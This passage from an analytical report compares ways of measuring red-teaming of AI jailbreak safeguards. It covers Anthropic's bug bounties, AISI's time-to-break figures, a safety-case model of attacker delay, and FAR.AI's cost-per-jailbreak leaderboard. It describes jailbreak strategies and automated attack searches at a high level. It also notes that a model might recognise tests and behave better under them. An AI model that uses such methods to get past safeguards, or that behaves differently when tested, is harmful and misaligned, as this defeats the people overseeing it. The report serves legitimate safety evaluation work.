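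Anthropic points out that real attackers have no such grader and would have to test the model's instructions by following them. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have patched them or investigated suspicious users. The demonstration was therefore easier in some ways than a real attack, and its single success doesn't show how often attacks would succeed in real use.

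### How Anthropic estimated the hours

None of these hours come from timesheets. For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided time into blocks of equal length and counted a tester as active in any block with at least one query. They multiplied the number of active blocks by the block length to get the total hours. To choose the block length, they asked 69 testers how long they had worked and picked the length that gave estimates closest to the answers.

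The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Sharma and colleagues also warn that respondents may overstate their hours, although each received $50 for the survey regardless of their answers.

The method undercounts the time testers spend thinking between queries. With five-minute blocks, as in a test Anthropic published in 2026, a tester who sends one query every half hour and thinks the rest of the time gets credit for ten minutes of work per hour. A script that sends a query every five minutes all night gets credit for the whole night. Automation seems to have made little difference in the first bounty, where leaving out queries sent faster than a person could type them changed the estimate by less than 150 hours. But a legal minimum based on such logs would favour scripts over testers who think carefully between queries.

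### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using eight questions on the same kinds of weapons. They call a finding "high-risk" if one method gets passing answers to more than five of the eight. The table also shows how many methods got passing answers to all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Passed on all eight |
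|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that refers suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A check on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The last design is meant for everyday use. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, for rewards of up to $35,000, and their one high-risk finding took 30 hours. The system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, so it avoids the main fault of the 2025 prototype.

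Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that nobody did, because no method passed on all eight questions. But they also define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions, and the high-risk finding passed on at least six of the eight. A law that required "no universal jailbreak" would have to specify which definition applies.

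Because the four designs received different amounts of testing, Cunningham and colleagues compare them by high-risk findings per thousand attempts. The rate fell from 0.019 for the oldest design to 0.005 for the newest. This may be a real improvement, but the newest design's rate is based on a single finding, which is weak evidence. If the newest design were as weak as the oldest, its 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time.

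A rate per attempt is also easy to improve without improving the model, because it falls as testers send more useless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues exclude users whose requests the classifiers rarely refused, since they may not have been red-teaming. That filter wouldn't exclude a team that kept repeating old jailbreaks, because the classifiers would refuse most of them.

Anthropic has also raised its rewards over time. Between the two papers, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It now also runs an ongoing bounty, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes as a way to assess its deployed safeguards continuously. A rule that counted only hours before release would exclude this testing.

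### Claude Fable 5 and the limits of a clean record

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public and uses the same underlying model, but adds classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, among other topics. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers these classifiers goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

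In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) judges that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". An external bug bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the total effort as "thousands of hours in total", shared among the American government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams, but doesn't give a figure for each. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that very broadly bypasses the safeguards, but doesn't set a number of questions that a jailbreak must work on to qualify.

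The system card also covers a much smaller exercise on what the model can do without safeguards. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops against an invented plant disease. That is 192 person-hours if everyone worked the full time, but they should not be counted as hours spent testing safeguards. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Anthropic calls this its strongest single piece of evidence on whether the model could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons.

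The bounty's 1,000 hours without a success imply an upper limit on the rate at which testers find universal jailbreaks. If they find them at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The 95 percent upper limit on *r* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent, ln(20)/*T*, or about 3/*T*.

After 1,000 hours without a success, the limit is 0.003 successes per hour, or one every 333 hours. If 1,000 members of the public then spend ten hours each attacking the model, they could find up to 30 universal jailbreaks on average without contradicting the test. The true number may be far lower, even zero.

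| Hours without a success | Upper limit per hour | Upper limit in 10,000 hours of public attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500, as in the invented law | 0.006 | 60 |
| 1,000, as in the Fable 5 bounty | 0.003 | 30 |
| 1,736, as in the 2026 classifier test | 0.0017 | 17 |
| 4,720, as in the first bounty | 0.0006 | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The first bounty and the public demonstration fit this calculation. No success in 4,720 hours is compatible with up to 2.4 expected successes in another 3,700 hours. The universal jailbreak in the demonstration would therefore not have been surprising even if the two systems had been identical.

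The limit of 3/*T* depends on three assumptions, none of which holds in red-teaming. One is that public attackers are as skilled as the testers. Most will be less skilled, but a few may be much better than anyone in the bounty. In the 2026 tests, bounty hunters made 569,000 attempts on the third design without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts from outside the programme then did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues add that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

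The calculation also assumes that a tester's first hour is as likely to succeed as the hundredth, but in practice people learn as they go. In the 2026 tests, universal jailbreaks of the oldest design took an average of 27 hours each, and the only one of the second design took 100. If a jailbreak takes one person 100 hours, a hundred testers working ten hours each will find nothing, while ten testers working 100 hours each might find several. Both groups would report 1,000 hours. Developers could make their totals more informative by also reporting how many hours their most persistent testers worked.

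Finally, the attempts have to be independent. Testers who read the same forums try many of the same ideas, so 1,000 hours might contain only 200 hours' worth of different attacks. The upper limit for 10,000 public hours would then be 150 instead of 30. After release, people also copy each other's successes, so the count understates the danger of a single discovery. But the developer can patch jailbreaks it learns about, so later attackers may face a harder target than the testers did.

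### Two disputed jailbreaks

Within days of the release, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, among other subjects.

Anthropic told the outlet that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. According to Anthropic, he had talked the model out of refusing, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. Anthropic also said that a review of recent usage had found no case of anyone bypassing the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

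The reply is plausible, and screenshots of general chemistry would be weak evidence of a serious failure. But refusal training is also a safeguard, so he may well have achieved a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic decided what would have counted as success only after the attack, using logs that outsiders can't see, whereas in the bounties it had set the pass mark beforehand.

A different report led to the model's suspension. On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. The controls ended on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

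Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

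If these results are right, the Amazon technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. Officials may have worried less about these flaws than about what else the technique could unlock.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. A re-test like this takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it shows only that the patch works against the attack that prompted it. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

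The thousands of hours of red-teaming did little to settle this dispute. Anthropic claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but the government had acted on a narrow one. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a model, since all current safeguards have such weaknesses. That seems a fair objection to a rule that allows no jailbreaks, but it doesn't address how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should step in.

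### Rating jailbreaks by severity

To answer that question, Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In its June 2026 proposal, a jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria:

- capability gain: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- breadth: how many different harmful tasks it works for
- ease of weaponisation: how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
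- discoverability: how easily somebody else could obtain the technique

The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score high on ease of weaponisation if it took little skill to use. The proposal sets no points or weights, so the overall rating can't be calculated yet.

The four criteria overlap with the attack potential scores in Common Criteria but omit the time taken to find the attack, so work that later attackers needn't repeat doesn't improve a product's rating. Publishing a jailbreak increases its discoverability and so makes its rating worse, as it should. Someone would have to keep the ratings up to date. If developers rate jailbreaks of their own models, they will have the same interest in a low score that Anthropic had in the dispute over the screenshots.

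### People and days at OpenAI

The figures for OpenAI's models given earlier are mostly counts of people and days, and converting a headcount to hours requires guessing how long each person worked. If the 70 or more Microsoft experts who tested GPT-5 each worked as long as the average active tester in Anthropic's first bounty, the total would be about 1,800 hours. If each worked one afternoon, it would be under 300.

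Anthropic's bounties tested only safeguards, while some of the outside work on OpenAI's models also examined their capabilities, work that OpenAI no longer calls red-teaming. A regulator comparing the two companies' totals would first have to sort the hours by purpose.

Even hours spent testing safeguards may not be comparable, because the safeguards work differently. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and its ChatGPT agent, explain that OpenAI's first classifier looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, and refers them to a more thorough check. The first stage of Anthropic's newer systems looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A hundred hours of testing could therefore be thorough for one company's first stage but barely test the weak points of the other's.

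### When testing has to stop

More red-teaming can also create risks. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models after incidents during tests. A model being tested for hacking ability needs tools and a realistic target, and it may reach real systems if the test environment has a security flaw.

A fixed minimum would have made that decision harder. A developer with 300 of its required 500 hours done would have had to either stop and delay its release or continue with a test setup it no longer trusted. A rule could avoid this by pausing the deadline for the remaining hours until the developer fixes the test environment, while still barring release until the work is complete.

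## The UK AI Security Institute: expert time needed to break safeguards

Anthropic's figure is the number of hours people spent searching for jailbreaks, whether or not they found any. The AI Security Institute (AISI) instead publishes how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak. By this measure, slow testers make safeguards look stronger than they are.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

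AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems. AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

In the most prominent result, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and over 7 hours to break another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold difference. Both tests targeted biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the second one. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that "huge strides are being made", but also that every system remained vulnerable.

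Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, gave times for other comparisons.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

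A developer could truthfully advertise that its model's safeguards take an expert five hours to break, even if an expert can break them in ten minutes on other subjects. Even within one category, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A law that required safeguards to withstand a certain number of expert hours would therefore have to specify which requests they must withstand.

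The time needed to break safeguards also depends on whether attackers have the model's weights. If a developer publishes them, an attacker can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring around it. The developer can't patch copies that other people already have. AISI found that safeguards on these open-weight models could be broken much faster than those on well-defended closed models.

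AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much developers invest in their defences. In data from a public competition it ran with the company Gray Swan AI, a model's general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in its resistance to attack. A developer therefore can't assume its next model will be harder to break just because it is more capable.

### Results from 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists no second edition of the report among its posts up to late October 2026, so later figures come from tests of single models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and couldn't verify the fix. That figure is for cyberattacks, so it isn't directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse. Still, it is far below the roughly 280 hours that another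 40-fold rise would have produced.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". That may well be true, but experts can still break a developer's best safeguards within a working day.

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks and didn't seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

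"Within hours" is vague, and Penligent has an interest in alarming its readers. But if its account is right, GPT-5.6 would score very well under a rule that counted computing time and rather poorly under one that counted the expert time needed to break its safeguards. The automated search may still have been worthwhile, because it could have removed weaknesses that would have taken only minutes to find.

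Attackers can also automate their work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An automated attack might take one hour of expert time and a great deal of computing power, in which case expert hours alone would understate the resources it required.

### What lies behind the 40-fold figure

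Davies himself calls the time to a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". One problem is that it depends on what the testers already know. AISI used a public attack the team knew about on the first system, but had to develop a new one for the second. The first system might have lasted for hours if nobody had published that attack, and an expert who already knew the second attack might have broken the second system in minutes.

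The ten-minute figure is still a fair measure of how weak the first system was at the time, since a real attacker could have used the same public attack. But it depends on both what attackers knew and how the developer built the system.

Luck also affects these times. Suppose each time comes from one tester, who has a constant chance per hour of finding a jailbreak. The times for two equally strong systems would then differ by a factor of 42 or more in about 5 percent of comparisons. The difference between AISI's two systems is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the true average times runs from about 1.1 to 1,600.

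The time needed to break safeguards can also vary enormously with the attacker's skill. In Anthropic's public demonstration, only four of 339 participants got through all the questions. One expert's time therefore can't separate the strength of the safeguards from the expert's skill, and a developer that could choose the expert could influence the result. Several experts would have to attack the same system independently, and AISI could then publish the range of their times.

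Attackers also improve over the years. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the time needed to break safeguards stayed at seven hours from one year to the next, the safeguards could still have become much stronger while attackers kept up. To check whether this had happened, AISI could have its current experts attack an older system they hadn't seen before.

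AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not be a good indicator of risk, because it doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. This is a reason to interpret the time needed to break safeguards carefully, whether it is short or long. A model whose safeguards are broken in ten minutes might do no harm if it knows little biology, and one that takes seven hours could still be dangerous if it knows a great deal.

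As a government body, AISI has an advantage over testers who depend on developers' fees for income. But companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI work with it voluntarily, so it still needs their cooperation to get access to models before release.

### Turning hours into a decision

Seven hours is most of a tester's working day but very little time for an attacker who plans to spend months. The last of AISI's five principles for evaluating safeguards, published in February 2025, is to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at AISI, show one way to do this with numbers. They apply all five principles to a hypothetical developer and end with a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level.

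The developer first describes the attackers it is worried about and lists its safeguards, which covers the first two principles. Experts then write a set of harmful requests to represent what an attacker would ask on one path to harm. This is hard if there are many paths. For malware, Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate programming, because an attacker who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the others. The developer would have to support that claim with experiments or expert judgement.

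The testers try to get the model to fulfill the requests. They may rephrase a request, split it up, and combine parts of several answers. A grader scores the result from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. For each tester, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards.

If a tester finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours, the curve might stay near zero until then and rise steeply afterward. AISI's published figures roughly mark when this rise begins. The rest of the curve matters too, because a tester with no universal jailbreak might still get a third of the requests fulfilled one by one.

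Grading details can change the curves a good deal. In the main version of the method, testers can submit an answer every five minutes and learn its score, which makes their work easier than a real attacker's. A more realistic version would penalise wrong submissions, since an attacker who relies on bad instructions loses time. But the penalty works only if testers don't know the right answers, and those who face the same requests repeatedly will learn them.

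#### Choosing and paying the testers

Clymer and colleagues devote an appendix to the red team and base much of it on AISI's third principle. Their pay scheme, described earlier, rewards contractors and outside bounty hunters for making the model look dangerous.

A varied team is better than several people with the same training, because it will try more kinds of attack. Testers may use whatever a novice could, including other AI models, social media, a cash budget and jailbreaks for sale on black markets. They may also attempt the requests in any order, whereas a real attacker has to do the early stages of a project before the later ones.

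The developer must not use the testers' attempts to train the safeguards, except through the patches it would make for any user. Otherwise the safeguards might get better at stopping only these testers.

Most of these choices shorten the measured time, so any error should make the safeguards look weaker than they are. But the developer could abuse the rule for dropping contractors who do much worse than the others, since an outsider would have to trust that it hadn't dropped its best ones. An auditor could check this by comparing the curve of every contractor who left with the curves of those who stayed.

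#### Bans and patches

If the developer banned accounts during the main test, testers would spend their time replacing them instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would become erratic. Instead, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust this figure to account for illegal methods that attackers might use but testers can't.

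The timing of patches needs a similar correction. In the example, the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through all the requests before the next update, but a novice working on a real attack would probably benefit from no more than three answers a day. The developer therefore patches the system in the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

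Patching jailbreaks can delay an attacker more than the difficulty of finding the first one. Suppose an attacker needs 210 answers, and each jailbreak takes seven hours to find and works for three requests before a patch stops it. He then needs 70 jailbreaks, which take 490 hours to find. This assumes the developer notices each jailbreak and the seventieth is as hard to find as the first. If the developer doesn't notice the first jailbreak, the attacker can keep using it, and the safeguards add only seven hours.

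#### From the curves to expected harm

The developer combines the adjusted curves and extrapolates them beyond the time the testers spent. This gives *E*(*r*), the extra time an attacker needs to get *r* requests fulfilled. Since testers differ, *E* is a distribution of times.

Experts next estimate how long attackers are willing to persist. Clymer and colleagues write this as a distribution *f*(*t*) over the time *t* that an attacker invests before giving up. If *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, then

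expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this twice, once as if it had not released the assistant and once with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the harm that the assistant adds. (In the paper's formula for harm without the assistant, the symbol for the unprotected assistant appears by mistake.)

The safeguards enter through *p*(*t*). Call the chance of success with an unprotected assistant *p*₁ and with a safeguarded one *p*₂. An attacker who makes *Q* requests per day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. With safeguards, he reaches the same point later:

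*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

In this model, safeguards reduce harm by delaying attackers, some of whom give up before they have made up the lost time, and not by making the answers worse. The same formula could also account for measures outside the AI system, such as better-protected infrastructure, which would lower the damage from an attack or its chance of success.

### An invented example

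Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each of which would do $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Half the attackers give up after 200 hours of work, 30 percent after 500, 15 percent after 1,000 and 5 percent after 2,000. The average attempt takes 500 hours, or about three months at 160 hours a month.

The figures in this example are all invented. Every 100 hours of work adds 0.2 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without the assistant, and 2 points with the unprotected assistant. The developer will release the model if it adds no more than $300 million of expected harm a year.

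| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1.0% | $100 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10.0% | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| Safeguards add 7 hours | 9.9% | $986 million | $886 million |
| Safeguards add 500 hours | 3.5% | $350 million | $250 million |

Safeguards that add seven hours make almost no difference in this example, because everyone in it is willing to spend at least 200 hours. AISI measured seven hours for an expert, and a novice would take longer. But even if novices took ten times as long, the assistant would still add $760 million a year. Increasing the time from ten minutes to seven hours, a roughly 40-fold improvement, can therefore be an achievement for the developer and still leave most of the risk in place.

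With 500 added hours, the assistant passes. The four-fifths of attackers who give up by then get no benefit from it, and most of the remaining harm comes from the most persistent fifth. (Under the paper's formula, attackers who give up before getting past the safeguards have no chance of success at all, less than if the assistant didn't exist. The example instead lets them do as well as they would have done without it. Otherwise the added harm would be only $200 million.)

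Showing that safeguards add 500 hours would take a lot of testing. A tester who works for 20 business days puts in 160 hours and might well fulfil no requests in that time. The developer would then have to extrapolate from zero successes. Clymer and colleagues recognise that extrapolation is difficult and recommend continuing the tests after release, giving testers months to look for jailbreaks. A rule based on how long safeguards take to break would therefore still need a minimum amount of testing, longer than the time the developer wants to prove.

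### The assumptions that matter most

The result for 500 hours is fragile. The next table changes one invented figure at a time.

| Change to the 500-hour case | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|
| No change | $250 million |
| Five in every 100 attackers persist for 2,000 hours instead of 200 | $380 million |
| Attackers need only half as long as the testers to get past the safeguards | $470 million |
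| The assistant's release doubles the number of attempts | $600 million |
| Attackers can all use a shared jailbreak that costs them no time | $900 million |

Each of these changes pushes the assistant over the developer's limit. The most important assumption for anyone deciding how to test is that the testers outperform the attackers. The safety case requires testers to be more competent on average than individual novices, with similar resources and strong incentives. This seems plausible for novices, since someone with no relevant experience and less than $30,000 is unlikely to outperform a professional at evading safeguards.

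The claim is much less plausible for a criminal group or a state, and Clymer and colleagues don't extend it to them. Their case assumes that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along the chosen path. If the model could also help experts, the developer would need a separate argument for experts, probably with much better testers. That argument might have to cover attackers like those in the EU code's definition, ten cybersecurity professionals with up to €1 million.

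The distribution of persistence is probably the hardest input to check. Testers' curves come from an experiment, but few people plan mass harm, and those who do rarely disclose how long they spend on it. The developer has to ask experts, who may disagree widely about the small group that persists longest. In the example, whether the assistant passes depends on the estimate for 5 percent of attackers.

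Expert judgement supports other parts of the case too, including the choice of requests, the adjustment for bans, and the claim that novices won't benefit from more than three answers a day. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its assumptions are false but that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. However, if each expert adds a margin of safety, the calculation may trigger alarms about harmless systems, and people may stop taking it seriously.

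The model must also behave in the test as it would in normal use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. AISI's *Trends Report* notes that models can sometimes tell a test from normal use, though researchers had not found one that deliberately underperformed without being prompted to. A model that recognised red-teamers and refused them more often would make its safeguards look stronger than they are, so developers can't rely on the 2025 argument indefinitely.

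The assistant's added harm also depends on what else is available. According to figures cited by AISI, open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If an equally capable model without safeguards became freely available, expected harm without the developer's assistant would rise from $100 million to $1 billion, and the assistant would add no harm, however weak its safeguards. The developer could then pass the test because the world had become more dangerous. AISI instead sees safeguards as a way to give governments and companies time to strengthen other defences before a dangerous ability becomes widespread.

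### When somebody shares a jailbreak

The calculation assumes that each attacker has to find a way past the safeguards alone, but in practice one person can publish a jailbreak for everyone. When attackers share their results, the time until the first success matters more than the average time each would need alone. Suppose 1,000 hobbyists try to break a model, and each would need 500 hours on average. If their chances of success are independent and constant over time, the first will succeed, on average, after each has spent about half an hour.

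Clymer and colleagues address this by simulating a sudden collapse. Attackers begin at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers already partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as someone with an unprotected assistant. When many runs with illustrative settings are combined, the annual rate of harm takes three months to exceed the threshold. The developer promises to fix the problem within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

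The safety case therefore depends on the developer noticing a break and responding before enough attackers have finished their work, not on the safeguards lasting. This is more realistic than preventing every jailbreak, because AISI has broken every system it has tried. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that a company can cut off access quickly, though a developer may be reluctant to do so without a government order.

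The three-month figure depends on the simulation's assumptions that a published jailbreak changes neither how many people try nor when they start. But a widely publicised jailbreak might attract people who would never have looked for one themselves, and they might start at once, while the developer was still working on a repair.

How quickly a developer must respond to a jailbreak also depends on how long the harmful project takes. If the project takes months of laboratory work, a jailbreak that lasts two weeks may not help an attacker much. If it takes only a few days, a one-month response is far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be this fast, and AISI's 2026 results for OpenAI's models concern cyber requests. For a fast threat, a regulator would need to know both how long an expert needs to find a new jailbreak and how quickly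 the developer can detect and block it, measured in hours or even minutes.

The developer of an open-weight model can't patch or withdraw the copies people have downloaded, so a shared jailbreak works for as long as people keep the weights. The developer's safety case would have to show that the model is acceptable even after somebody has removed every safeguard.

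## FAR.AI: the cost in dollars of breaking safeguards

The hours AISI publishes depend on which expert attacks the model. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead runs the same automated attacks on every model and reports how many dollars it cost to find an attack that works. In July 2026 it published results for four models as the AI Security Leaderboard, along with a minimum standard it thinks every frontier model should meet.

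### The same attacks on four models

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million different attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The attacks are static, meaning they never change in response to a model's answers.

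Timm and colleagues tested the models on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they filtered the attacks in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, which took 240,000 attempts. If an attack worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least three quarters of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

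| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Spending per universal jailbreak, random attacks | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of finding one, by domain | $102–206; biology over $14,200 | $307–581; biology over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

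FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report contradicts this. The $58 is the average for jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. For cyber requests alone, the average was $24. (It is lower because the overall count includes each jailbreak only once, however many domains it works in, while the overall spending covers all five.)

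FAR.AI's attacks found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, and neither did the model's bug bounty. GPT-5.6's result is harder to interpret because AISI reportedly found universal jailbreaks for it before launch. OpenAI's patches may explain part of the difference, but AISI's experts also adapt their attacks to a model's defences, which FAR.AI's method doesn't do. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods, including AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for a later version because they cost much more to run.

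### How the dollar figures are calculated

The $58 figure is FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. It implies a total cost of about $3,650 for the random search on Grok 4.5, and the $278 figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro implies about $5,000.

Timm and colleagues recognise that this average is crude. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten minor variations on one trick shouldn't count as ten weaknesses. They therefore also estimate the cost to an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

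cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. He tests each remaining candidate on 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85 percent of the time and one that works 75 percent of the time. If a share *s* of candidates survives the first check, he makes an average of 8 + 95*s* attempts per candidate.

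The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by *W*, the number of candidates expected to pass both checks. The correction is 1 if the successful attacks share no distinctive building blocks, and it rises as they share more of them.

If no candidate works, *W* is zero and the cost is infinite. In that case, Timm and colleagues set *W* to 3, for the same reason that the upper limit for Anthropic's bounty was 3/*T* after *T* hours without a success. In a pool of 1,000 candidates, this means that as many as 0.3 percent could be universal jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker would have to try 333 on average, and the $14,200 is based on that number.

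If 0.3 percent of the 100 million possible combinations worked, there would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. The $14,200 is also an average rather than a minimum. At that rate, about one attacker in ten would succeed after spending $1,420 or less.

### A hundredfold gap

The headline claim of FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), compares $58 with $14,200. These figures don't measure the same thing, because the first is spending per jailbreak and the second comes from the formula.

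The $14,200 limit looks too high. Timm and colleagues give the same limit for an attacker who skips the first check and tests every candidate on all 103 requests. An attacker who runs the first check needs only about eight attempts per candidate when nearly every candidate fails. If $14,200 is right for the attacker who skips the check, the limit for the one who runs it should be roughly $1,100. The limit is also the same for all four models, although the formula includes the price per attempt, which probably differs between them.

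A fairer comparison uses the wasteful attacker, who would spend $719 to $954 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, again leaving out biology. The two strongest models would then cost at least 15 to 20 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, and at least two to seven times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The true gap may be far larger, because $14,200 is only a lower limit. The ranking is more certain than the size of the gap, because it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

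These figures cover only what the model's provider charges for the attempts. They leave out the attacker's time, the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, and the replacement of banned accounts. An attacker who sends thousands of requests about nerve agents would presumably have a few accounts banned. On the other hand, the launch post says that FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks and that its headline figures are for a low-effort attacker. Timm and colleagues reasonably use the dollar figures to compare models rather than as real prices. Even if $14,200 were the real price, some of the novices Clymer and colleagues consider could afford it, since they have up to $30,000.

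### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard requires safeguards good enough that no known or easily discovered attack built from public techniques reliably gets usable help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. It doesn't require developers to do any particular amount of testing. Timm and colleagues say that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but that a model that fails it can be broken by attacks that other developers already know how to stop.

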